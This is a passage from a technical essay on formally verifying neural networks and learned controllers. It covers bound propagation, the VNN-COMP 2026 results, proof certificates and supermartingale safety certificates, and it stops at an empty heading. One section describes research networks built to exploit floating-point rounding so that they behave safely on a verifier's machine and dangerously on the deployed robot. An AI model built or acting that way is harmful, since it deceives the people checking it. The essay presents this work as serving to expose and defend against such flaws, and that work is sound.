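Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than Turing's problem of whether programs finish, so no AI system can faithfully formalise every possible text. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to methods that must work in all cases, and a person can still check the formalisation of a single specification.

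Engineers usually need a proof only for the program they intend to run, not a verifier that handles every program, and they can choose a program that makes the proof easy. For example, nobody has been able to prove that code running the Collatz procedure until it reaches 1 will finish for every starting number. If the programmer adds a counter that stops the loop after 1,000 rounds, the proof takes one line, because the number of rounds left falls by one each time. However, the new program may give up on some starting numbers that the old one would have handled. Necula's receiver works on the same principle. It rejects any code without a valid proof, including some safe code, and leaves it to the sender to write code that can be proved safe.

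An AI system that writes software can also follow this rule by discarding every draft for which it finds no proof. This helps only with the programs the system writes, not with its own neural network. Training produces the network's weights without a specification or invariants, so anyone who wants a proof about the network has to look for it after training.

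## Proofs about neural networks

A proof about a trained network usually shows that for every input in a given region, the output stays in a permitted set. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks used to choose how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible instructions. For example, one claim is that a network never clears the pilot to carry on when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. For image classifiers, the region usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the claim, called local robustness, is that the classification is the same for all of them.

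Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those in the region. If the delivery robot uses a network to detect people, one could prove that it still detects the person in a stored photograph after any slight change to the pixels. The proof would not cover a photograph of a different person in a different corridor.

### A small network bounded in three ways

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

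y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The claim is that y never exceeds 3.

Interval arithmetic can't prove this. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and the bound on y is 4. This bound is too high because the first sum reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1.

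Straight lines keep track of x₂. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Using this line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, which proves the claim.

To find the exact maximum, one can go through the cases:

- If both sums are positive, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
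- If only the first is positive, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is positive, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If neither is positive, y = 0.

The maximum is therefore 2, and the network reaches it at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation applies the straight-line method to networks with many layers. A widely used version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It works as follows:

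1. Find a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for the input z of each ReLU.
2. If *l* and *u* have the same sign, the ReLU either passes z on unchanged or always gives 0, so no approximation is necessary.
3. Otherwise, enclose the ReLU between two lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1.
4. Start at the output and work back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, use the upper line where the ReLU's contribution has a positive weight and the lower line where it has a negative one.
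5. The result is a linear function of the inputs. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes this function largest.

An extension called α-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the tightest bound. Every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search makes the bound looser but not invalid. The calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

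The lines are imprecise. In the small network, the upper line is 1 too high at z = 0, and such gaps add up in a deep network. The bound of 3 is too weak to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Branch and bound can tighten it by splitting the problem into cases by the sign of a ReLU's input. If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, then y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2, so this case needs no further split. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the line for the other ReLU gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still be 3. Splitting this case by the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives y = 2x₁ or y = x₁ + x₂, both at most 2. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four. The method β-CROWN tightens the bound within each case by using the case's defining condition, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.

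Solver methods build similar trees of cases in a different way. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, and its successor Marabou write the network as linear equations with limits on each variable, and add the negation of the claim. The Simplex algorithm, which solves linear problems, then looks for a solution while ignoring the ReLUs. If no solution exists, the claim is true. If Simplex finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLUs, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a ReLU, splits the problem into that ReLU's two cases and tries again.

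With *n* undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that the verification problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple limits on inputs and outputs. Every known exact method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case, and the practical question is how often that happens.

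### Results of the 2026 competition

When ACAS Xu was new, its 186 standard claims each took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now settle all 186, each within a 116-second limit. The competition runs every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a claim and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the claim or find a counterexample within that limit.

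The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the bounds described above with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. For 1,182 of these it found a counterexample, so the network failed. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 instances with tiny networks, and without them the share is 91%. Vibecheck came second with 92% of all instances. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a standard attack and then CROWN bounds without splitting, settled 46%.

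The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
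| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the tool proved all 18 claims about it. Some of these claims cover changes to only a single pixel, and a small enough input region leaves few ReLUs undecided. The shares for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers probably understate the tool's performance on ordinary images, because the benchmarks exclude claims that simpler CROWN methods can already prove. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these three benchmarks and four others in the main track, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

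The results are also hard to compare across years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for them, but this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verification tool α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. One network classified 84% of its test images correctly, and the tool proved that 66% would still be classified correctly if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy was 57% and the proved share was 35%. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs, can handle larger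 networks but gives only a statistical bound.

### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. Even so, eight of the 13 tools received penalties. Agate had 955, mainly because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner had one, while Vibecheck and third-placed PyRAT had none. The published count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many proofs were false.

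False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while no other tool reported more than 123. The results don't show whether ACT has a better method or made mistakes. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the claims with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs, although its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound" because it infers the range of outputs from samples and optimisation.

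SoundnessBench is meant to expose such errors. Some of its 60 instances contain planted counterexamples that were made hard for the usual attacks to find. A tool that reports a proof for one of those instances is wrong. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty. PyRAT found only seven counterexamples, compared with 45 for α,β-CROWN, but it left the remaining cases open and made no errors. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on another benchmark, SAT ReLU, which translates logical formulas with known answers into networks.

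### Certificates for networks

Proof certificates would settle the doubt about ACT. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou, a neural network verifier, to produce certificates. They knew of no other neural network verifier that did so at the time.

Their certificates follow the tree of cases. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5 in the small network, suppose that some input makes y greater than 2.5. Each of the three cases then leads to a contradiction:

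- If both sums are positive, y = 2x₁. Taking the limit x₁ ≤ 1 twice gives y ≤ 2.
- If only the first sum is positive, y = x₁ + x₂. Taking x₁ ≤ 1 once and x₂ ≤ 1 once gives y ≤ 2.
- If the first sum is negative or zero, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Taking x₁ ≤ 1 once and −x₂ ≤ 1 once gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2. A separate rule about ReLU then carries the limit over to y.

"Once" and "twice" are Farkas multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver has to find them, but the checker only has to multiply, add, compare, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

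*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) gives the general form of the certificate for one case. The equations of the case have the form Ax = 0, where the vector x lists all the values in the network, each with a lower and an upper limit. The certificate is a vector w for which wᵀAx is negative for every x within the limits. Any run of the network satisfies Ax = 0, so wᵀAx is zero and the run cannot fall within this case.

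On ACAS Xu, writing certificates increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. For harder problems, the obstacle is the size of the certificates. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a certificate can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and need a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is an attempt to shrink them. No method is likely to keep every certificate short, since that would imply that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which few theorists believe.

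The checker also has to be correct. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it can make some of the errors it should catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The developers used Imandra to prove that a certificate of this kind rules out a counterexample, and to prove the version of Farkas' lemma that this result depends on.

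*TorchLean* (2026) implements bound propagation in Lean. The certificate lists the bounds for each step of the network's computation, and a checker written in Lean recalculates them and accepts the certificate only if they match. TorchLean uses one description of the network both to run it and to verify it, which removes the risk that converting between file formats changes the network before verification.

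VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for claimed proofs. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

### Networks that compute differently from their models

The mathematics above treats a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order of operations can therefore change a result, and different processors and software libraries use different orders.

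In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack neural network verification. They efficiently searched for inputs on which a network violated a robustness claim that a complete verifier had approved. They also built networks that caused an incomplete verifier to produce wrong results.

A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations and still give bounds that don't hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function, and practically sound if they hold for the rounded outputs of the deployed network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. A network could do this with a neuron that computes the sum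 above, which gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and use the result as a switch. A robot's controller could then behave safely on the verifier's computer and dangerously on the robot. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to such attacks.

For an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a safety margin would absorb most of them. If the limit is 3, a proof that y stays below 2.9 leaves some room for error. A margin doesn't help against a supplier who builds the network to magnify the errors. Checking certificates with exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the robot still rounds when it runs the network. The verifier would have to model the operations of the deployed machine, including any that vary from run to run, and Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation.

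The competition's organisers ran into the same problem when they checked counterexamples. When an output is close to the limit, the exact network and the rounded one can put it on different sides. Since 2026, a counterexample that violates a claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and then apply exponentials, so a verifier needs tight linear bounds for these operations too.

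The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims of local robustness when each colour value may change by up to 1 step out of 255.

Text adds a further difficulty, because sentences don't have neighbourhoods as images do. The safeNLP benchmark includes sentences in which users ask a chatbot whether it is a machine. A language model converts several versions of each sentence into vectors of 30 numbers, and the claim to be proved is that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around these vectors. α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of the claims, but a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. Where a claim is proved, a new rewording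 may still fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't apply to it. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, not the much larger language model that produces the vectors.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whole language models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. The method bounds how far the model's next-word scores can move when the vectors that represent the input words change slightly. It estimates each bound from the model's derivatives and applies a safety multiplier. With a smaller multiplier, some of the bounds were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, random samples and targeted attacks found no violation in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. For changes of up to 0.002, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 reduced the certified share from 54% to 40%. Because the researchers chose the multiplier by testing, the result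 is weaker than a proof, and their search may have missed a violation.

These claims all concern stability under small changes. If a language model gives dangerous advice, a proof of robustness would only establish that it keeps giving the same advice when the input changes slightly.

### Compact proofs and unexplained noise

Another line of research aims at proofs about a model's average performance over all its inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers with a single attention layer that are meant to return the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. Gross and colleagues used explanations of the models' algorithms to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

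The longest proof runs the model on every list. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers and lists of four there are 16.8 million lists, and each further position multiplies the total by 64. The shortest proof states only that accuracy can't be below zero, which gives no information about the model. Useful proofs lie between these extremes, and a good explanation of how the model works makes them shorter. Suppose the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it. A proof could then check, for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets enough extra attention, and check separately that the model copies each number correctly. Combining these results could give a lower bound on accuracy over all lists without running the model on any of them.

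*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program V(θ, E) that takes a model's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The program must be sound for any explanation, so a wrong explanation gives a bound that is loose but still valid. Researchers can therefore grade explanations by how tight a bound they give and how little computation they need. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked with the same method.

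The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for the weights exactly, and what is left over looks like noise. Suppose the noise has 100 parts, each of which can shift the model's output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the directions vary like coin tosses, the total shift is typically about 0.1. A short proof can't include a check of how the parts combine on each list, so it has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the same way and the total is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model nearly always gets it right, but the proof fails. Calculating the actual shift for every list would make the proof succeed, but would require the long computation again. In a model with more layers, each layer can also magnify the errors from the previous one.

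Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with an estimate of what typically happens. This might work for larger models, but it gives a heuristic estimate instead of a proof, and a model whose errors happen to reinforce each other could be much less accurate than estimated. Their models lacked MLP layers and layer normalisation, which are standard parts of a language model, and they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying much. The task was also unusually easy to specify, since every list has one correct answer.

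## Proved bounds on the probability of failure over time

A proof about a network in isolation covers one input and one output, but a robot's controller acts many times on a single trip, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Some of what happens is random, so engineers usually can't prove that nothing will ever go wrong. They can still prove an upper limit on the probability that the system ever reaches a bad state. The proof involves no sampling, so the limit is certain if the world model is accurate.

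The main tool is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the bad states all have high numbers, and the number tends not to rise as the system moves, then the system is unlikely to reach a bad state. The idea is older than computers and began with systems that involve no chance.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov used such functions to prove that a system settles at a resting point. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x). A Lyapunov function V meets three conditions:

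- V is zero at the resting point.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls along every path, which means that ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 away from the resting point.

For example, if a robot closes the distance x to its charging point at the rate x, then V = x² works, because V falls at the rate 2x². The system can never leave the set of states where V is below a given level, because V would have to rise.

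Barrier certificates, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004, use this last property to prove safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. In the basic version, the function B satisfies:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 in every state, so B never rises.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. Let *v* be its speed and *d* its distance from the wall, and take B = v² − d. While the robot brakes, *v* changes at the rate −0.5 and *d* at the rate −v, so B changes at the rate 2v × (−0.5) + v = 0. If the robot starts braking at 1 metre per second, 1.5 metres from the wall, B starts at −0.5 and stays there. At the wall, *d* would be 0 and B would equal v², which can't be negative, so the robot never hits the wall. The proof doesn't require calculating the robot's path.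 It works like the loop invariant for the approaching robot, with continuous motion in place of the rounds of a loop.

### Supermartingale certificates and Ville's inequality

The delivery robot needs a weaker condition, because it sometimes comes near a person however well it drives. Its certificate may rise on some steps, as long as the expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than the current value. A sequence of random numbers with this property is called a supermartingale. A gambler's wealth in a casino is an example, since he may win a round but doesn't gain on average.

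A supermartingale certificate for safety is a function V of the state such that:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state.
- From any other state s, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(s).

The probability of ever reaching a bad state from s is then at most V(s). This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale starts at M₀ and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most M₀/λ.

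The proof works by freezing the sequence as soon as it reaches λ. After *n* steps, the average over all runs is still at most M₀. Frozen runs have a value of at least λ and the others have a value of at least zero, so λ times the probability of reaching λ within *n* steps is at most M₀. This is true for every *n*, so it is true without any time limit. Setting λ = 1 and M₀ = V(s) gives the bound on risk.

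*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes these functions as the probabilistic counterparts of barrier functions and program invariants. Each replaces a claim about a whole run, which may be endless, with a condition on single steps.

### A certificate for the delivery robot

The values are V(Clear) = 0.0012, V(Near) = 0.012, V(Collision) = 1 and V(Goal) = 0. Only Clear and Near need checking, because the trip ends at Collision or Goal.

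From Clear, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0012, which equals V(Clear).

From Near, it is 0.99 × 0.0012 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011188, which is less than 0.012.

The risk per trip is therefore at most 0.0012, slightly above the exact figure of 0.00111. The exact probabilities, 1/901 for Clear and 10/901 for Near, also form a certificate, and no valid certificate can have lower values.

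Forgetting that the robot can come near a person more than once gives V(Clear) = 0.001 and V(Near) = 0.01. The expected next value from Near is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099, which exceeds V(Near) = 0.01, so this function isn't a certificate.

A robot can avoid collisions by never moving, so engineers usually also want a proof that the system reaches its goal. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a function *V* of the system's state that can prove both. *V* must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − *p*) in the unsafe states. Until the system reaches its target or *V* reaches that threshold, the expected value of *V* must also fall by at least a fixed ε > 0 at every step. If these conditions hold, then with probability at least *p* the system reaches the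 target without entering an unsafe state.

The delivery robot's certificate doesn't qualify because the expected value of V doesn't fall when the robot is in Clear. Lowering V(Near) to 0.0115 fixes this. The expected next value is then 0.00115 from Clear and still 0.011188 from Near, so V falls by at least 0.00005 in expectation at each step. Dividing all values by 0.0012 gives the required scale, with 1 at the start and 833 for a collision. This proves that the robot reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.9988.

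### How a network becomes a certificate

Four states need only four numbers, but a robot with a position and a speed has infinitely many states. Older methods look for a polynomial V by convex optimisation, which restricts them to polynomial dynamics and scales poorly with the number of dimensions. Žikelić and colleagues instead train a neural network to be V. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the network meets the conditions, so they pair the learner with a verifier:

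1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first controller.
2. The learner trains V, and adjusts the controller, to meet the conditions at a set of sample states.
3. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and looks for violations.
4. If it finds none, V is a certificate. Otherwise it passes the violating states to the learner as counterexamples, the grid becomes finer, and the loop repeats until it succeeds or runs out of time.

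The delivery robot shows why the learner should aim to meet the conditions by a margin. For the bad guess above, the verifier would return Near as a counterexample. If the learner raises V(Near) only as far as necessary, to 0.01099, the condition at Clear fails, because 0.1 × 0.01099 is more than 0.001. Raising V(Clear) just enough to fix this breaks the condition at Near again. These minimal repairs approach the exact probabilities but never reach them, whereas setting V(Clear) to 0.0012 and V(Near) to 0.012 meets the conditions immediately.

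A grid has finitely many points, and the conditions must also hold between them. The verifier relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change: if L is a Lipschitz constant of a function, inputs a distance *r* apart give outputs at most L × r apart. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants for V, the controller and the dynamics, and suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state then has these effects:

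- V at the present state changes by at most L_V τ.
- The controller's action changes by at most L_π τ.
- The next state changes by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, since both the state and the action have changed.
- V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1) τ.

The expected drop in V can therefore shrink by at most Kτ, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1). If the expected drop exceeds Kτ at every grid point, V also decreases in expectation everywhere in between. For example, with K = 50 and τ = 0.001, the expected drop at each grid point must exceed 0.05.

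The verifier also needs the average of V over the random disturbances, which generally has no formula when V is a neural network. Žikelić and colleagues divide the range of disturbances into intervals, use interval arithmetic to find an upper limit for V on each, and add up these limits weighted by the probabilities of the intervals. The sum is at least as large as the true average.

### Success probabilities proved so far

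Žikelić and colleagues tried the method on three systems with two-dimensional states, allowing three hours for each run. They proved success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. The last result allows a failure probability of up to 9.6%, which is 80 times the bound for the delivery robot.

The method worked better when it could retrain the controller than when it had to certify a finished one. With fixed controllers that had little training, the search for a certificate failed on all three systems. Retraining the controller together with V gave 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed for the pendulum.

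High probabilities are difficult to prove because V must reach 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe states. For 99.9999%, it has to rise from 1 at the start to a million, and a function that steep has a large Lipschitz constant and needs a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. For a small example network, their method gives an estimate of 4, compared with 10 from the earlier method.

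With both changes, they proved a bound of 99.9999% for four two-dimensional systems, in average times between 42 and 175 seconds. Proving the same bound for one three-dimensional system took about eight minutes. For another three-dimensional system, a robot moving in a plane, they proved 99.99% but not 99.9999%. In four dimensions, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

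*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) covers systems that move in continuous time under continuous noise. Its method divides the state space into boxes and bounds how badly V could violate a condition anywhere inside each box. The training loss is the weighted sum of these bounds. When the loss reaches zero, V is a valid certificate and needs no separate verification. During training, the method splits boxes where the bounds are too loose and merges neighbouring boxes that pass easily.

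Kong and colleagues measured how computing time grows with the number of dimensions in a standard random process. Proving a 95% probability of success took 14 seconds in two dimensions, 11 minutes in three, 71 minutes in four and almost 32 hours in five. A 2025 method by Grigory Neustroev, Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina ran out of memory in three dimensions on the same process. Kong and colleagues also trained and certified a controller that takes a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover to forward flight. The controller succeeded in every simulation, but the proof guarantees only the 95% probability of success they had set as their target.

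| Work | System | State dimensions | Proved probability of success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | Up to 3 hours |
| Badings and colleagues | Obstacle avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Four-dimensional test system | 4 | 99.99% (5 of 10 attempts) | Up to 90 minutes |
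| Kong and colleagues | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the systems and computers differ and Badings and colleagues work in discrete time. The growth within the last system is more informative. The number of boxes can rise exponentially with the dimension, and the five-dimensional proof already needed 342,208. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, because each joint has an angle and a speed.

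A common argument for neural certificates is that they take far less computation to check than to find. The British programme Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple planned and Nora Ammann now directs, considers them promising for this reason. The argument probably holds for the five-dimensional process, since a checker has to go through the boxes only once, while training goes through them repeatedly. But the checker's work also grows with the number of boxes. Zeroth Research, a non-profit with a grant of about £1.17 million from the agency behind the programme, calls this "curse of dimensionality" its biggest challenge in Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*.

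Kong and colleagues reach ten dimensions by giving up part of the guarantee. They check the conditions at a million random states instead of in every box, which takes 94 seconds. This makes it almost certain that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the state space. If the conditions do fail somewhere, the method gives no bound on the risk. For example, suppose V is 1 for Collision and 0 for the delivery robot's other three states. The conditions fail only in Near, but V would put the risk at zero. In a continuous model, the states just before a collision could all fit within 0.013% of the space.

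Reinforcement learning may also provide certificates, because it often estimates a value function, the discounted reward that a policy can expect from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, and under some technical conditions, subtracting this function from a constant gives a certificate. The theorem concerns policies that meet their specification with probability 1, so it doesn't yield figures such as 0.0012. The experiments used a small grid world in which the researchers could calculate the value function exactly. A large network would only approximate it, and the result would still need the same check as any other proposed certificate.

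### Probabilistic model checking

Abate and colleagues confirmed their results with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Such a tool can compute the probability of failure directly for a finite world model, without needing a certificate. Its usual input is a Markov decision process, which leaves the choice of actions open.

Suppose the delivery robot has two options when a person is near. It can move on, which leads to a collision with probability 0.01 and otherwise back to Clear. Or it can wait, which leads to a collision with probability 0.006, back to Clear with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves the robot in Near. Waiting is safer in any single step, but it may last for several steps. To find the highest possible risk, the model checker solves

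c = 0.1 × n

n = max(0.01 + 0.99 × c, 0.006 + 0.494 × n + 0.5 × c)

The highest possible risk is c = 0.00132, for a robot that always waits. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest, 0.00111, for a robot that always moves on.

The maximum covers every policy that chooses between these two actions, so even a controller designed to cause collisions would have a collision probability below the specified limit of 0.002. An engineer who doesn't trust a learned controller can limit its actions and prove a bound for all policies, without analysing the controller's network. A certificate can establish the same kind of bound if its condition holds for every available action. Here V(Clear) = 0.0014 and V(Near) = 0.014 satisfy the condition for both moving on and waiting.

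Specifications can also concern the order of events, such as "the robot reports each encounter before the next one". The tool translates such a rule, written in temporal logic, into an automaton, a small machine whose state records what has happened so far. For this rule, the state records whether a report is outstanding. The tool then pairs each state of the robot with each state of the automaton and analyses the combined model. This increases the number of states, which is already the main obstacle for model checkers.

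### When the probabilities are known only within a range

The calculations above treat the chance of a collision as a known number, while an interval model gives it a range. In the earlier example, *q*, the probability of a collision from Near, lies between 0.005 and 0.02, which puts the worst-case risk at about 0.0022 per trip for a robot that can't wait. The certificate with V(Near) = 0.012 doesn't hold across this range. With q = 0.02, the expected next value from Near is 0.98 × 0.0012 + 0.02 = 0.0212, well above 0.012.

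A single certificate written in terms of *q*, with V(Clear) = q/9 and V(Near) = 10q/9, covers the whole range. From Clear, the expected next value is 0.1 × 10q/9 = q/9, which equals V(Clear). From Near, it is (1 − q) × q/9 + q = 10q/9 − q²/9, which is at most V(Near). The risk is therefore at most q/9 for every *q*, and the robot meets the limit of 0.002 whenever *q* is at most 0.018.

In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) automate this for systems with infinitely many states. They treat the unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so the ordinary rules for certificates apply. A solver then searches for a polynomial V. Their program can also split the parameter range into a part where the specification holds and a part where it fails, as the value 0.018 does for the robot. So far they have tested it on random walks with continuous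 positions.

A shared parameter can give a tighter bound than separate intervals. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors, and people move between them, so that the collision risk is *u* in one and 0.02 − *u* in the other. The total risk is never more than 0.02. If an interval model specifies only that each risk lies between 0 and 0.02, its worst case is 0.02 in both corridors, which gives a total of almost 0.04. But each parameter adds a dimension to the search.

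If the true value of *q* lies outside the range, none of these bounds is guaranteed to hold. Giacobbe and colleagues propose monitoring the deployed system for signs that the certificate's condition no longer holds. In their example, a robot climbs a hill. Under the model, it moves forward with probability 3/4 and slips back with probability 1/4 at each step, so its distance from the target falls on average. The monitor places imaginary bets on slips, starting with a wealth of 1, and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. With a stake of 0.4, its wealth grows by 30% after each slip and shrinks by 10% after each forward step. If the model is right, the average change is zero, so the wealth is a supermartingale and, by Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the hill is steeper than expected and the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically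 reaches 20 after about 40 steps.

This would help less for the delivery robot. If *q* rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the only visible sign is more collisions, so the monitor would detect the increase only through the accidents it was meant to prevent. It could detect a rise in the number of encounters with people much sooner.

### Large disturbances, endless operation and cameras

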